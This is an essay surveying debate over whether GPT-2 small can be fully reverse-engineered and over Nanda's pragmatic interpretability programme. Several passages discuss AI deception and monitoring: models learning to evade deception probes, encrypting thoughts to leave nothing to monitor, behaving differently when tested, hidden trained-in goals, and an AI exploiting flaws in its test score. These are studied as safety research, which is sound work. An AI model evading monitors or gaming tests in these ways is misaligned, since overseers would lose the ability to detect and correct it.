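A commenter on Gao's post argues that weaker methods are limited in what they can achieve, because many of them find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. For example, developers might train a model until a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, stops flagging signs of deception. The model may then have become honest, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way that the probe misses.

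The commenter adds that choosing methods by their score on the signal is safer than training against it. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate models, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe flags 90 of those and no honest ones. If they discard the flagged models, 10 of the remaining 910 are deceptive, or about 1%. Training a deceptive model against the probe would instead push it toward whatever the probe can't detect.

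One commenter thinks that understanding the model should help because developers could find and correct the cause of a failure, and that it may be harder to evade. Someone else replied that the problem could be worse, since a model might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to monitor. Even then, the model would have to decrypt those thoughts to act on them, so a complete explanation of its weights would have to include the decryption.

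An incomplete explanation of a model might miss deception. In a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin pointed out that deception could be in the 10% of a model that researchers don't understand, or even the last 1%. The ceiling argument therefore supports nearly complete coverage, which is also the hardest part of the standard to meet.

### The case that nobody can meet it

The top commenter on Gao's post argues that nobody can hold all of a model's detail in mind, or be certain of even one answer without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. That leaves a weaker goal, for a person to give approximate arguments that are still much more robust than anything simpler methods provide. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this goal, but says that self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice, and asks why anyone would still call it ambitious.

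For GPT-2 small, the weaker goal looks more promising. An approximate argument can allow for backup heads if researchers ablate them together with the heads they replace, as Wang and colleagues did. But it is hard to know when they have found all the backups. Nobody has shown that this is impossible for a model with 144 heads, though it gets much harder when the units are thousands of neurons or features.

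Nanda's team has a different reason for doubt. They think networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. In their view, interpretability research has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest.

How much this matters depends on how quickly importance falls as we go down a ranking of the heuristics from most to least important. Suppose a model has a million heuristics whose contributions add up. The table compares two invented cases.

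| Contribution of heuristic number k | Share from the top 100 | Share from the top 1,000 | Number needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/k² | 99.4% | 99.9% | 61 |
| Proportional to 1/k | 36% | 52% | About 866,000 |

In the first case, a person could read a nearly complete explanation in an afternoon. In the second, a short explanation would miss about half of what the model does. Real heuristics interact, so neither case is a realistic model of GPT-2.

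Some evidence points towards a long tail. Nanda's team reports that larger autoencoders pick up new concepts that smaller ones left in their error terms, so the error isn't just interference from superposition. Goodfire's explanation of why its model predicts "her" also had to become many times larger to withstand an adversary. Neither result measures how long the tail is in GPT-2.

Several of the team's other reasons for pessimism don't apply to GPT-2 small, because it is a small model that computes one next-token distribution. One is that modern models work through long conversations, random sampling and calls to outside tools, which makes their algorithms much more complex. Another is that the team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for the most capable systems. But superposition across layers, dictionary error and self-repair do apply to GPT-2 small.

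### The comparison with biology

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts replies to the claim that faithful explanations of complex networks become too complex to use. He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The complexity of living things hasn't discouraged biologists, and he thinks AI researchers should be equally ambitious.

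Nanda makes the same comparison but expects less from it. He told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability researchers are trying to develop a biology of AI, and that networks may be too complex for anyone to understand fully. He agrees that these researchers have big advantages over neuroscientists, because they can see every activation and rerun a network with only one thing changed.

The comparison supports doing the research, but it doesn't show that full understanding is possible. Biologists have learned many useful things without fully understanding any animal.

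### The pragmatic programme

Nanda once hoped for full reverse engineering, but by the time of the interview he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before competition pushed companies to deploy very powerful ones. He said his view of the field had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He thinks models are too messy for interpretability to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, but he doesn't expect any other approach to guarantee this either, so he would combine several imperfect safeguards.

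*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) and a longer post by Nanda's team describe what the team does instead. They choose a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and then a proxy task, a test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning. In open-ended exploration, they aim to know within two weeks whether an idea is working.

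The Sonnet result is one of their main examples. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of research. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, but this was enough for the task.

GPT-2 small is a poor choice of subject by this standard. Nanda's team thinks it differs so much from current models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team thinks projects on it can still be great, but sets a higher bar for showing that they have a convincing North Star and proxy task.

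The programme keeps more of the ambitious goal than its name suggests:

- The team calls reverse engineering "one bet among several" and says that it shouldn't stop. They can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment.
- They would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked on an important task.
- A proxy task can test understanding directly. It could be a prediction about what an intervention will do, or a search for a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

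They reject approximation error as the measure of success. They also accept that, in a strictly technical sense, they are giving up on complete reverse engineering.

### Does success on a task show understanding?

A team can succeed at a task without understanding the model. In the hidden-goal exercise, teams with sparse autoencoders succeeded, and Nanda often cites this as evidence in favour of sparse autoencoders. But his team notes that the teams in the exercise had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

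*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that this is a general problem. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, and then others compare their results with those of simpler methods that don't require it. Work survives if it beats the simpler method, whether or not it explains anything. This objection is fair if the aim is understanding, but if the aim is to make a particular system safer, it makes sense to prefer the simpler method when it works equally well.

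Another objection is that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for how they will be useful. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only projects that would prove useful within ten years. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* had already discussed in 2023 whether a promising approach needs a worked-out plan for its use.

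Nanda's team agrees that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though its members disagree about how much. They believe researchers do too much of it because it is enjoyable. They find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded. That uncertainty weakens the case for moving people away from it, which depends on how many are doing it now.

### What would failure by 2028 show?

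A commenter in the thread on Gao's 2028 prediction market doubted that anyone would have a fully understandable model by then. They argued that ambitious research could still be worthwhile, because they expected the abstractions developed along the way to help.

Their example was sparse autoencoders, which depend on assumptions about how models organise their activations. If researchers studied smaller systems rigorously, they could find out how those systems actually do so and revise the assumptions. The commenter worried that people often use the belief that full understanding is unattainable as a reason not to do rigorous work. Gao replied that a prediction market needs a clear line somewhere, and invited the commenter to create one that measured what they cared about.

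Gao is right about markets, but a NO in 2028 would be weak evidence against the research. It could mean that the goal is impossible, that it needs ten more years, or that too few people worked on it. How the attempts failed would be more informative. If explanations kept getting longer while their scores hardly improved, that would support the view that GPT-2 is mostly a long tail of heuristics. After a YES, it would still be unclear whether the result helps with larger models.

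### Whether AI systems could do the work

The commenter who made the ceiling argument thinks researchers could still reach full understanding in time, partly because they may be able to automate much of the work. The commenter considers an agenda promising if it could produce something useful after ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its current results look very limited.

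Nanda's team already counts it as a success that AI agents can carry out some investigations, but answering a question about one behaviour is much easier than explaining a whole model. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, says it is still hard to turn a model's internal representations into concepts people can understand. It suggests researchers may need different units, or methods that let users query and edit models in ordinary language. It also warns that a model's own account of its reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what happened inside it, so someone still has to check the mechanism.

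Full interpretation of GPT-2 suits automation in that software can test a description by simulating activations. Paulo and Belrose had little success with this, but much stronger models than the one they used are now available, so their experiment doesn't show how well current systems would do. An AI system that optimised for its test score could also exploit flaws in the test much faster than people could find them.

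### Facts, definitions and priorities

Several of these disagreements are factual, and research could settle them, at least in principle. They include how long GPT-2's tail of heuristics is, how often behaviour fails to distinguish two hypotheses, how much knowledge transfers to new architectures, and whether a detailed explanation is harder for a model to evade than a probe. Whether AI systems can produce explanations that pass strong tests is also a factual question.

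Other disagreements are about what "full" means. Suppose AI systems produced an account of GPT-2 with a million entries, the account passed every test, and a person could look up any entry but had read only a few thousand. Gao and the leading commenter could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether anyone fully understood the model. In the strictest version of the goal that the commenter considers, a person has to answer questions about the model without delegating to another system. Gao's post doesn't say how much one person has to know. The commenter's complaint that a good approximate account is no longer "ambitious" is also partly about how to use a word.

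Some researchers instead want to understand the principles that allow a language model to talk, ideally well enough to write a program that does it, just as someone can understand an engine without a description of every part of the car. Such an account could be short and very illuminating, but it would leave out most of what GPT-2 has learned.

The choice between the ambitious and pragmatic programmes also depends on priorities. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone who agreed on the facts but expected AGI later could reasonably put more effort into interpreting GPT-2. The leading commenter likes most of the ambitious agendas, wants them to continue within a wider mix of research, and suspects that their own view of what to do may not differ much from Gao's.
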